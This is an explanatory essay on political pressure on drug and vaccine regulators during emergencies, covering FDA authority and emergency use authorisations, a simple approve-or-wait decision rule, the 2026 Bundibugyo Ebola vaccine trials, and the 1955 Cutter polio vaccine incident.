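# Political pressure on public agencies to approve technology during emergencies

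## What do regulators decide in an emergency, and what counts as political pressure?

Most countries forbid the sale of a medicine until a public agency, called a regulator, has examined the evidence for it. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has about 18,000 staff (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*). Examining the evidence takes months, and gathering it usually takes years. During an epidemic or a war, presidents, ministers, patients, companies and generals press the agency to approve products sooner, sometimes on less evidence than it would normally accept. In 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it worked. In 2020 the White House and the FDA clashed over how long to monitor volunteers in COVID-19 vaccine trials. A government that builds advanced AI in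 its own laboratory could face a similar conflict, with the urgency coming from a rival state rather than a virus.

### Who decides at the FDA

When a company applies to sell a new drug, reviewers at the lower levels of the agency (physicians, statisticians, chemists and others) first examine the trial data. They are career staff, meaning permanent civil servants, and work in separate centres for drugs, for vaccines and other biological products, and for devices. For a difficult product, the agency may also call an advisory committee of outside experts, which reviews the evidence, usually in public, and votes on advice the agency need not follow. The head of a division, office or centre then signs the decision.

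Legally, though, the officials who sign emergency authorisations do so under delegated power. Congress gave that power to the secretary of health and human services, a political appointee in the president's cabinet. Under FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023), the secretary delegates nearly all of it to the FDA commissioner but keeps the right to approve regulations on "highly significant public issues". Under FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025), the commissioner lets centre directors, most of their deputies and the chief scientist grant or deny emergency authorisations, but can still make those decisions personally. Avalere Health's *Who Will Approve a COVID Vaccine in the US?* points out that the secretary keeps the power by statute, whatever the delegations. The custom that scientists decide therefore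 depends largely on their superiors choosing not to step in.

The White House has no place in this chain, but it has power over the people in it. The president nominates the commissioner, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss both the commissioner and the secretary. An acting commissioner can serve for 210 days when the post is vacant, though Lupkin notes that the limit restarts when a nomination fails. The post was vacant at the end of 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary had resigned in May, the White House had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination in November, and the administration then named Sara Brenner, a health official with White House ties, as acting head, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*.

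Leadership at the level below has been no more stable. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that at least ten people led one of the two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026, whereas the two directors in post at the 2024 election had served nine years and almost four years. A director a few months into the job has probably not built up the standing needed to refuse a cabinet secretary.

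### Approval, emergency use and recommendation

Approval (for vaccines, licensure) is full permission to market a product for the uses on its label. Until 1938 the FDA had little power over drugs; a law of that year required proof of safety, and a 1962 law added proof of effectiveness, as the timeline in the National Academies' *Accelerated Approval* sets out. Since 1962, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the FDA has had to refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The legal definition, which another court opinion on Justia quotes, is evidence from "adequate and well controlled investigations" by qualified experts, good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will do what its label claims. (A variant from 1992, accelerated approval, lets the agency rely on an early laboratory measure and requires a later trial to confirm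 the benefit.)

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission to use an unapproved product, or to use an approved one in an unapproved way. The secretary of homeland security, defence or health first determines that an emergency or a serious threat of one exists. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify EUAs. The FDA may then issue them for individual products after consulting, as far as time allows, the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the government's preparedness office. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets the criteria, almost all of which differ from those for approval.

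| | Approval | EUA |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | "Substantial evidence" that the drug will have the claimed effect | "Reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective" |
| Safety | Tests show that the drug is safe as labelled | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
| Controlled trials | Required | Part of the evidence "if available" |
| Other treatments | No bearing on the test | No adequate, approved and available alternative |
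| End | The secretary withdraws it, normally after notice and a chance of a hearing | The emergency declaration ends, or the FDA revokes it |

The phrase "may be effective" is flexible. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA acknowledges that it allows a lower level of evidence than approval does, and lists animal and test-tube results among the evidence the agency may consider, case by case. Between February 2020 and March 2021, FDA issued more than 400 emergency use authorisations for COVID-19 products, from ventilators to vaccines, based on widely varying kinds of evidence (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). An official who has authorised a product on thin data can therefore truthfully tell critics that the decision was lawful.

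The FDA can also set itself stricter standards than Congress did. In October 2020 it published guidance on what it expected from a COVID-19 vaccine: large trials with a median safety follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, safety data on "well over 3,000" vaccinated people, and at least five severe cases of the disease in the placebo group. The EUA statute contains none of these numbers. The guidance was not legally binding, but it is far more useful than the statute for judging whether the agency gave way to pressure, because outsiders can check whether a vaccine met the numbers.

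In the United States, the CDC recommends who should get a vaccine and when, while a different agency authorises it. Both agencies answer to the same health secretary. A CDC recommendation cannot make an unauthorised vaccine legal, and a licensed vaccine can stay on the market without one, but doctors and insurers pay close attention to it. So a politician who wants a vaccination campaign by a certain date needs both agencies to agree. The CDC also has some emergency powers of its own, such as issuing instructions for using an approved product in ways that depart from the label. CDC (2022) delegated this power from the agency's director to the head of its immunisation centre.

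### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a product that harms people or does nothing for them, which is a wrongful approval, or hold back a product that works, which is a wrongful delay. Both errors cause deaths, but the harm from a wrongful approval is easier to trace. When a bad vaccine paralyses a child, investigators can identify the child, the date, the batch and the official who signed the licence. The parents can sue, and a legislature can summon the official. When a good drug arrives a year late, the people who die during that year die of the disease, just as people did the year before. Nobody can show that the drug would have saved any particular one of them, since even good drugs fail some patients. The deaths from delay have to be calculated as the difference between total deaths without the drug and the total expected with it.

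In the United States, critics drew attention to delays partly by comparing the country with others. From the 1970s to the 1990s they complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached patients in other countries first. Without a foreign comparison, or a group of patients who know which drug they are waiting for, a wrongful delay can go unnoticed.

The usual conclusion is that regulators lean towards caution, because they are blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones. That seems broadly right in ordinary times, and it means that outside pressure to hurry can correct a real bias. But approvals of useless drugs are harder to spot than approvals of harmful ones, because people who take a useless drug and recover tend to credit the drug, and those who die appear to have died of the illness. Under the FDA's rules on trials (*Adequate and well-controlled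 studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations), the purpose of controls is to separate a drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. In an emergency, the bias may well run the other way, because delay becomes very visible when a whole country is waiting for the same product and the news carries a daily death count.

### Four things people call pressure

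Some of what people call pressure is help. A government can pay for more reviewers or trial sites so that an agency reaches a decision sooner without changing its criterion for approval. Governments can also reduce an agency's capacity. BioSpace puts the FDA's losses in the staff cuts of early 2025 at about 3,500 people. Faster review can also be given as a favour. CBS News describes an FDA voucher programme that expedited drugs the Trump administration liked, and reports that Democrats in Congress and outside legal experts doubted whether it met the agency's own scientific standards.

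A minister might instead ask the agency to change its criterion, for example by accepting a shorter follow-up, a smaller trial, or a laboratory result in place of survival. Elected governments are entitled to set the standards that regulators apply, and Congress did so openly and in advance when it adopted the weaker criterion in the EUA law. Such a request becomes a problem when it comes in the middle of a decision and concerns one product. In 2020, news outlets reported that the White House had blocked the FDA's two-month guidance (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). The FDA put its advice to manufacturers into the briefing papers for an advisory committee and published the full guidance hours later.

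A president can also announce the decision before the agency has made it, by calling a drug a cure or naming the day vaccinations will start. The formal standard for approval stays the same, but reviewers now know that a refusal will embarrass the president. If the agency approves the product, the public cannot easily tell whether the reviewers were persuaded by the evidence or gave in to pressure.

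Political pressure can also take the form of threats to officials' jobs, budgets or reputations. Threats are the hardest form to document, because they are rarely written down and officials who leave usually have several reasons. Makary's departure from the FDA illustrates this difficulty, although it involved no emergency. In Tobacco Reporter's *Former FDA Head Accuses Administration of Favoring Vape Industry* (2026), he accuses White House and health department aides of pushing for more vape approvals and "catering to lobbyists". The article links that conflict to his resignation, but also cites POLITICO's reporting that disputes over abortion medication, drug reviews and management played a part. The White House had not responded to POLITICO when the story ran, so this remains one side's account.

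Politicians are the most conspicuous source of pressure, but companies also lobby, and patients petition and protest. Legislators use appointments to press agencies in whichever direction they favour. Lupkin reports that senators opposed to abortion wanted assurances about the abortion pill before they would confirm Heidi Overton as head of the FDA, while The Straits Times' *White House pulls FDA chief nominee Heidi Overton before hearing, Axios says* (2026) mentions another senator's worry that the FDA had been too lenient on fruit-flavoured vapes. The military has a formal role under the EUA law. Once the defence secretary determines that a military emergency exists, the health secretary has 45 days to decide whether to open the emergency route.

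Pressure also comes from inside agencies, where reviewers see the same death counts as everyone else and leaders want to help. Internal pressure can slow a product down too. In April 2025 Brenner, then the FDA's second most senior official, directed vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 shot, according to Associated Press reporting cited by CBS News. The FDA approved the shot the next month, with restrictions and follow-up requirements it had not imposed before.

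### Telling a held standard from a bent one

The term "political pressure" covers all of this, so the intensity of public demands on an agency is a poor guide to what happened inside it. Three facts about a case are more useful: the agency's criterion before the pressure, its criterion when it made the decision, and what happened afterwards. A standard has held if the agency decided by the criterion it set before the pressure came, and has bent if the pressure led it to use a weaker one.

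It is difficult to establish whether an agency relaxed a criterion because of political pressure. Agencies sometimes do so for good scientific reasons, and then the record should contain a new finding that explains the change. They also allow some slack. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre in 2020, said that a median follow-up of seven weeks instead of two months would not be a problem, since the weeks of review would add more safety data anyway. That adjustment is small, and anyone can examine the reason for it. The outcome should be judged separately, because an agency can avoid harm by luck after bending its standard, and holding to the standard can also do harm.

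In a hypothetical case, a new fever is killing 200 people a week. In March the regulator publishes its criterion for an emergency permit: a trial of 1,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, must show that the drug reduces deaths within 28 days. By early May, 600 patients have finished the trial. The drug lowers the amount of virus in their blood, but it is too soon to tell whether it prevents deaths. The health minister wants hospitals to have the drug now.

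If the minister pays for twenty more trial hospitals, and the regulator decides on all 1,000 patients in June instead of at the end of July, the regulator has kept its standard, however hard the minister pushed. If the regulator instead issues the permit in May based on the blood results, it has relaxed its standard, because it changed its criterion from deaths to virus levels between March and May and no new finding explains the change.

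Suppose the trial continues to the end of July, and patients still volunteer for it even though they could get the drug without risking a placebo. If 50 of the 500 placebo patients died and 49 of the 500 on the drug, hospitals spent twelve weeks giving patients a drug with side effects and no detectable benefit. If the figures were 50 and 30, the drug cuts deaths by 40 per cent, and the early permit saved up to 80 lives a week, or 960 by the end of July. In both cases the regulator relaxed its standard on the same evidence, and in May it could not have known which result the trial would produce. If it had refused the permit and the drug worked, up to 960 more people would have died, and nobody could have identified which patients the drug would have saved.

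## When does an emergency justify accepting weaker evidence?

Real regulators in emergencies face the same choice as the one with the fever drug. The case for speed is strongest when the disease is deadly, because if the drug works, an extra week of testing leads to many deaths it could have prevented, whereas delaying a headache drug for a week does little harm. In an epidemic, early approval can save even more lives, because people who never fall ill don't infect others. But the case for speed assumes that the drug probably works and does limited harm if it doesn't.

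### A rule for approving or waiting

Suppose that waiting w weeks would settle whether a product is good. Let p be the chance, on today's evidence, that it is good. Let V be the deaths it would avert each week if it is good, and H the deaths it would cause if it is bad. Approving now saves V·w lives with probability p and costs H lives with probability 1 − p, so the regulator should approve now when

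p·V·w > (1 − p)·H

Suppose a vaccine has a 90 per cent chance of being good, its trial will finish in 8 weeks, and approving it would cause 10,000 deaths if it is bad. If a good vaccine would avert 1,000 deaths a week, the expected deaths from waiting are 0.9 × 1,000 × 8 = 7,200 and the expected deaths from approving now are 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so the regulator should approve. If doses are so scarce that the vaccine would avert only 50 deaths a week, the expected deaths from waiting fall to 360 and the regulator should wait. The two are equal when the vaccine would avert about 139 deaths a week.

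The second answer assumes that H stays at 10,000 even though far fewer people get the vaccine. If the deaths come from side effects, a twentieth of the doses should cause about a twentieth of the deaths. H then drops to 500 and the right side to 50, so the regulator should approve after all. Scarcity is a reason to wait only if most of the harm depends little on the number of doses, as when a failed vaccine discourages people from getting other vaccines. Waiting is easier to defend when doses are plentiful and V is low because the epidemic is fading.

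The rule also gives the lowest p at which approval makes sense, which is 56 per cent if approval averts 1,000 deaths a week and 96 per cent if it averts 50 (with H still at 10,000). *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo, 2019) estimates that 59 per cent of products that enter the last phase of trials are approved. An official who claims that p is 90 per cent for a product in mid-trial should therefore have a specific reason. Of the four numbers, p is probably the easiest to inflate under pressure, because outsiders can check a death count or a trial schedule but not an official's hunch.

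### What the rule leaves out

Vaccines go to healthy people, most of whom would never have caught the disease. If a vaccine kills one recipient in 10,000 and 100 million people take it, 10,000 people die. A trial that vaccinates 15,000 volunteers would have one or two such deaths on average, and more than a one in five chance of having none. Many people also think that killing a healthy person is worse than failing to save a sick one. A regulator who gives a death from the vaccine five times the weight of a death from the disease would still approve in the first example (7,200 against 5,000), but one who gives it eight times the weight would not.

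Early approval can also ruin the trial meant to provide stronger evidence, because volunteers may refuse a placebo once they can get the product from a doctor. Suppose the 10,000 deaths from a bad vaccine would occur evenly over the eight weeks, at 1,250 a week. If approval ends the trial and nobody discovers the problem, expected deaths from the vaccine grow by 125 each week, and after about 58 weeks they exceed the 7,200 lives that early approval is expected to save. Safety monitoring would probably catch a vaccine that dangerous sooner, but it is much worse at catching one that has no effect.

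Lost public trust is harder to measure. People who believe that a regulator gave in to a president may refuse the next vaccine, even if it is a good one. A regulator can also lose trust by stalling, so protecting trust doesn't always mean waiting.

### How strict should a trial be?

A regulator can also decide in advance how much evidence to demand. Under the usual convention, a useless drug will pass any one trial by luck about 2.5 per cent of the time. A looser threshold lets through more useless drugs but misses fewer good ones, and it allows smaller, faster trials.

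Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used US data on how much death and disability each disease causes to calculate the threshold that would minimise the expected harm to patients from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the threshold was 24 to 28 per cent, roughly ten times the convention. For prostate cancer it was between 1 and 2 per cent, which is stricter than the convention.

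Shomesh Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020) extended the method to epidemics in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics During Epidemic Outbreaks*. They found that the more infectious and deadly the disease, the smaller the best trial and the looser the best threshold. For COVID-19, they calculated a best threshold of 7.1 per cent for a treatment and 13.6 per cent for a vaccine if each patient infected two others. If transmission started higher and then fell, the best thresholds were 14.4 and 26.4 per cent.

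These results support the case for speed, but a 26 per cent threshold would let through more ineffective vaccines. If three of ten candidates work and all three pass, about two of the seven ineffective ones would pass too, so nearly two in five approved vaccines would not work. At 2.5 per cent, the share is about one in eighteen. The calculations also need side-effect figures that nobody has at the start of an epidemic. Still, if an agency published a looser threshold for deadly epidemics before the next one began, it would not be bending its standard by using that threshold. AIDS patients argued for something similar in the 1980s, saying that people with a fatal disease and no treatment should be free to accept more risk.

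### Do regulators wait too long?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the FDA almost always errs towards delay. He calls the people who die waiting for good drugs an "invisible graveyard". He points in part to off-label prescribing, where doctors give an approved drug for a condition for which the FDA never reviewed it. The practice is common and most doctors value it, so he doubts that the agency's tests of effectiveness are worth the delay.

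Estimates of the deaths caused by slow drug approval and prevented by caution are rough. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that FDA delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives a decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews after 1992 saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in that period but later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

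Gieringer's range is so wide that it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. It also leaves out the useless products that companies never bring forward because they expect them to fail. The off-label argument is weaker than it looks, because off-label drugs have already passed safety tests, and David Radley and colleagues (2006) found little or no scientific support for about three-quarters of off-label prescriptions. The comparison with other countries has also changed since the 1980s, as the FDA now often reviews new drugs faster than European regulators, and much of the remaining wait is the time companies need to run their trials.

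Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, models how long regulators wait to approve a drug in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). In his model, data on a drug arrive gradually, and at each point the agency can approve it or wait to learn more. Approval is hard to reverse because withdrawing a drug shows that the agency made a mistake. Waiting keeps both choices open, so it has value even when the drug looks good. But waiting also has a downside for the agency, which grows as patients and journalists complain. The agency approves the drug when its estimate of the drug's quality is high enough that the value of learning more no longer outweighs this downside.

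Carpenter tested this on several hundred drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient organisations and more news coverage. This influence did not require bribes or threats. The finding complicates Tabarrok's account, because the agency does respond to the harm caused by delay, at least when someone makes it visible. But relying on pressure to correct for delay is risky, because patients with a well-organised lobby get quicker decisions than equally ill patients without one. In an epidemic, the strongest pressure may come from a politician facing an election.

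### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species that had no approved vaccine or specific treatment. By the end of November the authorities had counted 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*. The real toll could be higher because fighting keeps health teams away from many patients. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes the outbreak as the country's deadliest and the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history.

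One vaccine, Merck's Ervebo, was available from the start. It protects against the more common Zaire species, and tests in monkeys and ferrets suggested that it might also offer some protection against Bundibugyo. On 31 July, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended testing it in a large, final-stage Phase 3 trial without a separate Phase 2 trial first (The Standard's *WHO clears path for Ebola vaccine trial as Bundibugyo outbreak surges*). They cited the urgency of the outbreak, and the vaccine was already licensed. A month later, WHO (2026) advised countries to use Ervebo against Bundibugyo only within research protocols and called for a randomised ring trial.

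In a ring trial, researchers find a confirmed patient and enrol the people around them. These people are at high risk of falling ill, so the trial needs far fewer participants than one that recruits from the general public. A 2015 ring trial in Guinea tested Ervebo, an Ebola vaccine, against the Zaire species of the virus. Researchers vaccinated some rings at once and others three weeks later. Ana Maria Henao-Restrepo and colleagues (2017) reported no cases from the tenth day onwards in the rings vaccinated at once, compared with 16 in the others.

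The Congolese trial, called Tumaini (Swahili for "hope"), began in late October. Contacts can receive a vaccine from 1 to 21 days after exposure, and the Ervebo part tests whether the vaccine reduces severe cases and deaths, not whether it fully prevents infection (Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*). Researchers can add other vaccines to the same trial. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed the first one designed for Bundibugyo, which joined on 30 November after the Congolese regulator agreed (CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). CEPI, a coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, expected one from Moderna to follow shortly. The first group for the Oxford vaccine is 200 volunteers, and a WHO official expected initial results in January 2027.

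Much of the effort to move faster has gone into shortening the wait (w) without lowering the standard for approval. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of an Ebola vaccine that may not work. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has agreed to take up to 1.5 million doses if the trial succeeds and regulators approve the vaccine (Cullinan (2026), *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine*). African and European regulators have said that developers using familiar technologies may skip some toxicity studies (allAfrica (2026), *African, European Regulators Push Ebola Vaccine Trials*).

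Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that treats patients in the outbreak and supports the trial, went further on 9 November and called for an end to the research-only restriction on Ervebo. *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026), from MSF's research centre Epicentre, argues that the vaccine has a well-established safety record, that the trial will reach only a small fraction of those at risk, and that children under 12 may wait even longer for a Bundibugyo vaccine, whereas Ervebo's licence covers everyone from the age of one. Children account for a third of the deaths (allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026)). MSF's teams also saw fewer confirmed cases, and signs of lower mortality, among people vaccinated before the outbreak (allAfrica's *Ebola*). This evidence is encouraging but weak, because people who got Ervebo in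 earlier outbreaks may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as working in a clinic or seeking care sooner.

The approve-or-wait rule gives MSF some support. Between 23 September and 28 November, 2,226 people died, or about 236 a week. In Ituri, the worst-hit province, only 9 per cent of MSF's patients had been on the list of known contacts (The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb* (2026)). If that share held everywhere, vaccinating listed contacts could avert at most about 21 deaths a week, not counting the people they would have infected. If Ervebo has an even chance of working, the expected gain over the ten weeks between MSF's appeal and the first results is about 105 lives. The rule therefore favours release if an ineffective Ervebo would cause fewer than 210 deaths, which seems likely given its safety record. The remaining danger is that vaccinated people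 relax their precautions.

The best argument against wider use of Ervebo is that it could slow the trial. Suppose there is an even chance that Tumaini identifies a vaccine that could halve the deaths once teams can use it widely. Each week of delay in finding it would then lead to about 59 more deaths, and a two-week delay would cancel the gain from releasing Ervebo early. Contacts who can get Ervebo without joining the trial may well not join, which would slow the testing of all three vaccines. These figures are guesses, and a different p would change them, but they suggest that where the doses go matters more than whether MSF or WHO is right in general. Giving Ervebo to people in areas the trial doesn't reach does the trial little harm, but offering it freely to contacts in Bunia, where the trial is recruiting, could delay it considerably.

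Congo asked for 500,000 doses of Ebola vaccine in August and received 70,000, with 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for frontline and health workers (allAfrica). MSF has been running its own study of 20,000 frontline workers since 19 September (Boursorama's *Ebola en RDC : MSF appelle à élargir d'urgence l'accès au vaccin Ervebo* (2026)). At the end of November, WHO's emergency committee asked for faster trials that keep the same scientific, ethical and safety standards (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)).

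The case for releasing the two new vaccines early is much weaker. Neither has a safety record from earlier outbreaks, and Moderna's first African trial, with about 224 healthy volunteers in Uganda, was announced only on 27 November (allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026)). For these vaccines, p is lower and H is largely unknown, and trial results that could settle both may come within weeks.

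## What went wrong when the Salk polio vaccine was licensed within hours?

In April 1955, the announced results of a very large trial showed that the Salk polio vaccine was safe and prevented the disease. The US government licensed the vaccine the same day, and within two weeks some doses were paralysing children. The trial's findings were sound, but companies were selling vaccine under looser safety checks than those used in the trial.

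Polio paralysed 21,000 Americans and killed 3,145 in 1952, according to *How a New Polio Vaccine Faced Shortages and Setbacks* (Roos, 2020). Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, funded his research and organised the 1954 trial. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* gives the study population as 1,829,996 children.

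The Laboratory of Biologics Control, a unit of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) within the Public Health Service, oversaw vaccines, and the FDA had no part in the decision. The laboratory recommended licences, which the secretary of health, education and welfare, Oveta Culp Hobby, issued. The laboratory then released each lot, or production batch.

### What the advisers had in front of them

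On 12 April Thomas Francis, the University of Michigan scientist who had analysed the trial, announced the results in Ann Arbor to 500 scientists and physicians and 150 reporters (Invention & Technology's *1955* compares the scene to a film premiere). Neal Nathanson, who joined the investigation of the later cases, recalls in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* that the vaccine was 60 to 90 per cent effective. Paralysis was no more common among vaccinated children.

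The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) gives the fullest account of what followed. Outside advisers met the laboratory's chief, William Workman, in Ann Arbor that day and reviewed Francis's results and the laboratory's new minimum requirements for making the vaccine. They agreed unanimously that the evidence justified licensing. Hobby licensed six companies. By the end of the next day the laboratory had released 13 lots, four of them from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California.

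The advisers could learn nothing about Cutter's vaccine from Francis's results. Five companies had made vaccine for the trial, but the foundation used only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to reduce variation. The companies' records also covered only the lots they wanted to sell, not those they had thrown away, so nobody outside a factory could tell how often its process failed.

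Workman had a more specific reason to worry. Between August and November 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist in his laboratory, tested six samples of Cutter's vaccine, and three of them paralysed monkeys. According to the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, she told Workman, but he never told the licensing committee. The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020) draws on Offit's history of the incident. The Public Health Service's published calendar of events has no entry for Eddy's result. Even if children never received vaccine from the lots she tested, her result was evidence that Cutter's process could leave live virus behind.

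### Who wanted to hurry

The foundation wanted children protected before the summer, when polio spreads. In August 1954, eight months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, it ordered up to 27 million 1 ml doses to keep the companies' production lines running. The laboratory also wanted vaccine ready for the summer if the trial succeeded, so it began reviewing companies' records in January 1955. A week before the announcement, Workman and the director of NIH visited Francis for early data.

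The public was also waiting. Hobby later told a Senate committee that no one could have foreseen the demand, but that is hard to believe of a disease that closed swimming pools every summer. The government's calendar lists no order from her or President Eisenhower to cut corners. The pressure came mostly from a shared expectation, which the officials judging the vaccine felt as much as anyone.

### From the first cases to the restart

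On 24 April a doctor in Pocatello, Idaho, reported that seven-year-old Susan Pierce had a fever and paralysis in the injected arm. She died three days later. The Public Health Service heard of a case in Chicago on 25 April and of five more in California the next day, all in children who had received Cutter's vaccine about a week earlier. On 27 April the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour.

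Advisers who met on 29 and 30 April supported the recall but thought vaccination with the other companies' products should continue. A smaller group met the following week and asked the companies for data on all the lots they had made, including failures. It then suggested pausing injections until scientists had inspected every factory. Scheele recommended a nationwide suspension on 7 May.

The government let vaccination resume one company at a time, clearing most of Parke Davis's existing stock on 13 May and Lilly's two days later. It announced stricter requirements on 27 May. By 6 June about a million Lilly doses had passed the new tests, according to The Press' *Vaccine Passes New Tests* (1955).

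### Why formaldehyde left live virus behind

The companies grew the virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered the fluid and treated it with formaldehyde at 37°C for at least six days. Formaldehyde stops the virus from infecting cells, but the dead virus can still prompt the body to make antibodies. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, by Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, explains why Salk thought the process was safe and why he was wrong.

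In one example, untreated virus fluid contains about two million infectious units per millilitre, and each day of formaldehyde treatment cuts that number about 250-fold, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. After two and a half days, half a millilitre contains about one unit, and ordinary tests can't measure any further decline. Salk extended the line, which at six days gives one infectious unit in 125 million ml, far more vaccine than the whole country was about to use.

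The prediction holds only if formaldehyde reaches every particle at the same rate. If bits of kidney tissue shielded one particle in 100 million, the curve would match Salk's for the first two and a half days. After that, it would stay at one infectious unit per 50 ml however long the treatment lasted, and one child in fifty would get live virus.

The three statisticians also found departures from the straight line in production data. They examined five successive lots from one company, made up of 104 separately treated components, 12 of which still had live virus when treatment should have finished. They plotted the decline in virus for those 12 and for 17 clean components. In 26 of the 29, the curve bent away from the line in a way that would have made Salk's method underestimate the remaining virus. The bend was about as large in the clean components as in the contaminated ones, so a company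 couldn't use the early readings to tell them apart.

### Why the tests missed it

If the process couldn't guarantee safety, the tests had to. During the 1954 trial, three laboratories (the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's) tested the vaccine before any child received it, and the foundation's advisory committee then had to approve it. The checks had consequences. When two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the makers' own, the committee postponed the trial for four weeks. (By 1956 specialists who reread the slides thought those lots had been clean, but in 1955 officials still believed the failures were real.)

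For the licensed vaccine, the laboratory returned to its usual practice of reading the company's records and testing a lot only if it chose to. It had released 40 lots by 27 April. Before release, it had finished its own tissue culture tests, which look for virus growing in living cells, on about half of them, and monkey tests on six. It released the other 20 or so based on the paperwork and a routine sterility check.

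Even a lot that passed could contain live virus. If a lot has m live units per millilitre, spread at random, a test of v millilitres misses them all with probability e^(−mv). With one live unit per litre, a half-litre test misses it about 61 per cent of the time, yet about one 1 ml dose in 1,000 contains live virus, so about 100 of 100,000 children given one dose each would receive it. Testing 20 monkeys at 2.5 ml each, the minimum under the 1956 rules, would miss it about 95 per cent of the time, assuming that a monkey is as sensitive as a cell culture. The laboratory would have to test about 4.6 litres to reduce the chance of a miss to 1 per cent.

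The tests also mislead when every lot is equally contaminated. If each lot contains one live unit per litre, a company using the half-litre test will discard about two lots in five and sell the rest, which are just as contaminated. The discard rate is the warning sign, but the records omitted it. Cornfield and colleagues therefore proposed judging a run of lots together. If 20 lots in a row pass a 4.5-litre test, a regulator can be about 99 per cent confident that no more than five doses in 100,000 contain live virus.

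### How many people did it harm?

Published figures on Cutter's vaccine vary widely, mostly because they count different things. About 400,000 people received the vaccine. Only some of its 17 lots caused trouble, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 120,000 contaminated doses from those lots. Adding 100,000 household contacts gives the paper's figure of 220,000 people "exposed". That total is probably also the source of the 200,000 "infected" on DocsTeach, a US National Archives teaching site.

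Figures for mild illness can only be rough estimates, because most polio infections resemble a cold or cause no symptoms. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives 70,000 cases, while a web page titled *The Cutter Incident* gives 40,000.

Paralysis is easier to count, and the total grew as cases came in. By late May the Public Health Service knew of 59 paralysed vaccine recipients. In 1956 Cornfield and colleagues counted 61, plus 97 family and community contacts, for a total of 158. Most later accounts give 164, and the "200" in some of them looks like rounding. Counts above 250, such as the one in Nathanson and Langmuir's *The Cutter Incident* (1963), include all polio cases, many without paralysis. Most sources report ten deaths, though Roos reports eleven.

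The evidence that the vaccine caused these cases is strong. Among the children who received Cutter's vaccine in the foundation's school clinics, 35 developed polio within about a month, compared with five in a normal year. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 paralysed recipients, as it usually did in monkeys that researchers had injected with live virus.

### Haste, Cutter or weak rules?

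Cutter plainly did something worse than its competitors, though the difference may have been one of degree. Nearly five million people received the other companies' vaccine, and 19 of them developed paralysis, a rate that ordinary polio could mostly explain. But Wyeth's recipients had 11 cases of polio where two would be normal, and the company withdrew one lot. The government's epidemiologists examined those cases in *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955), which was marked "not for publication".

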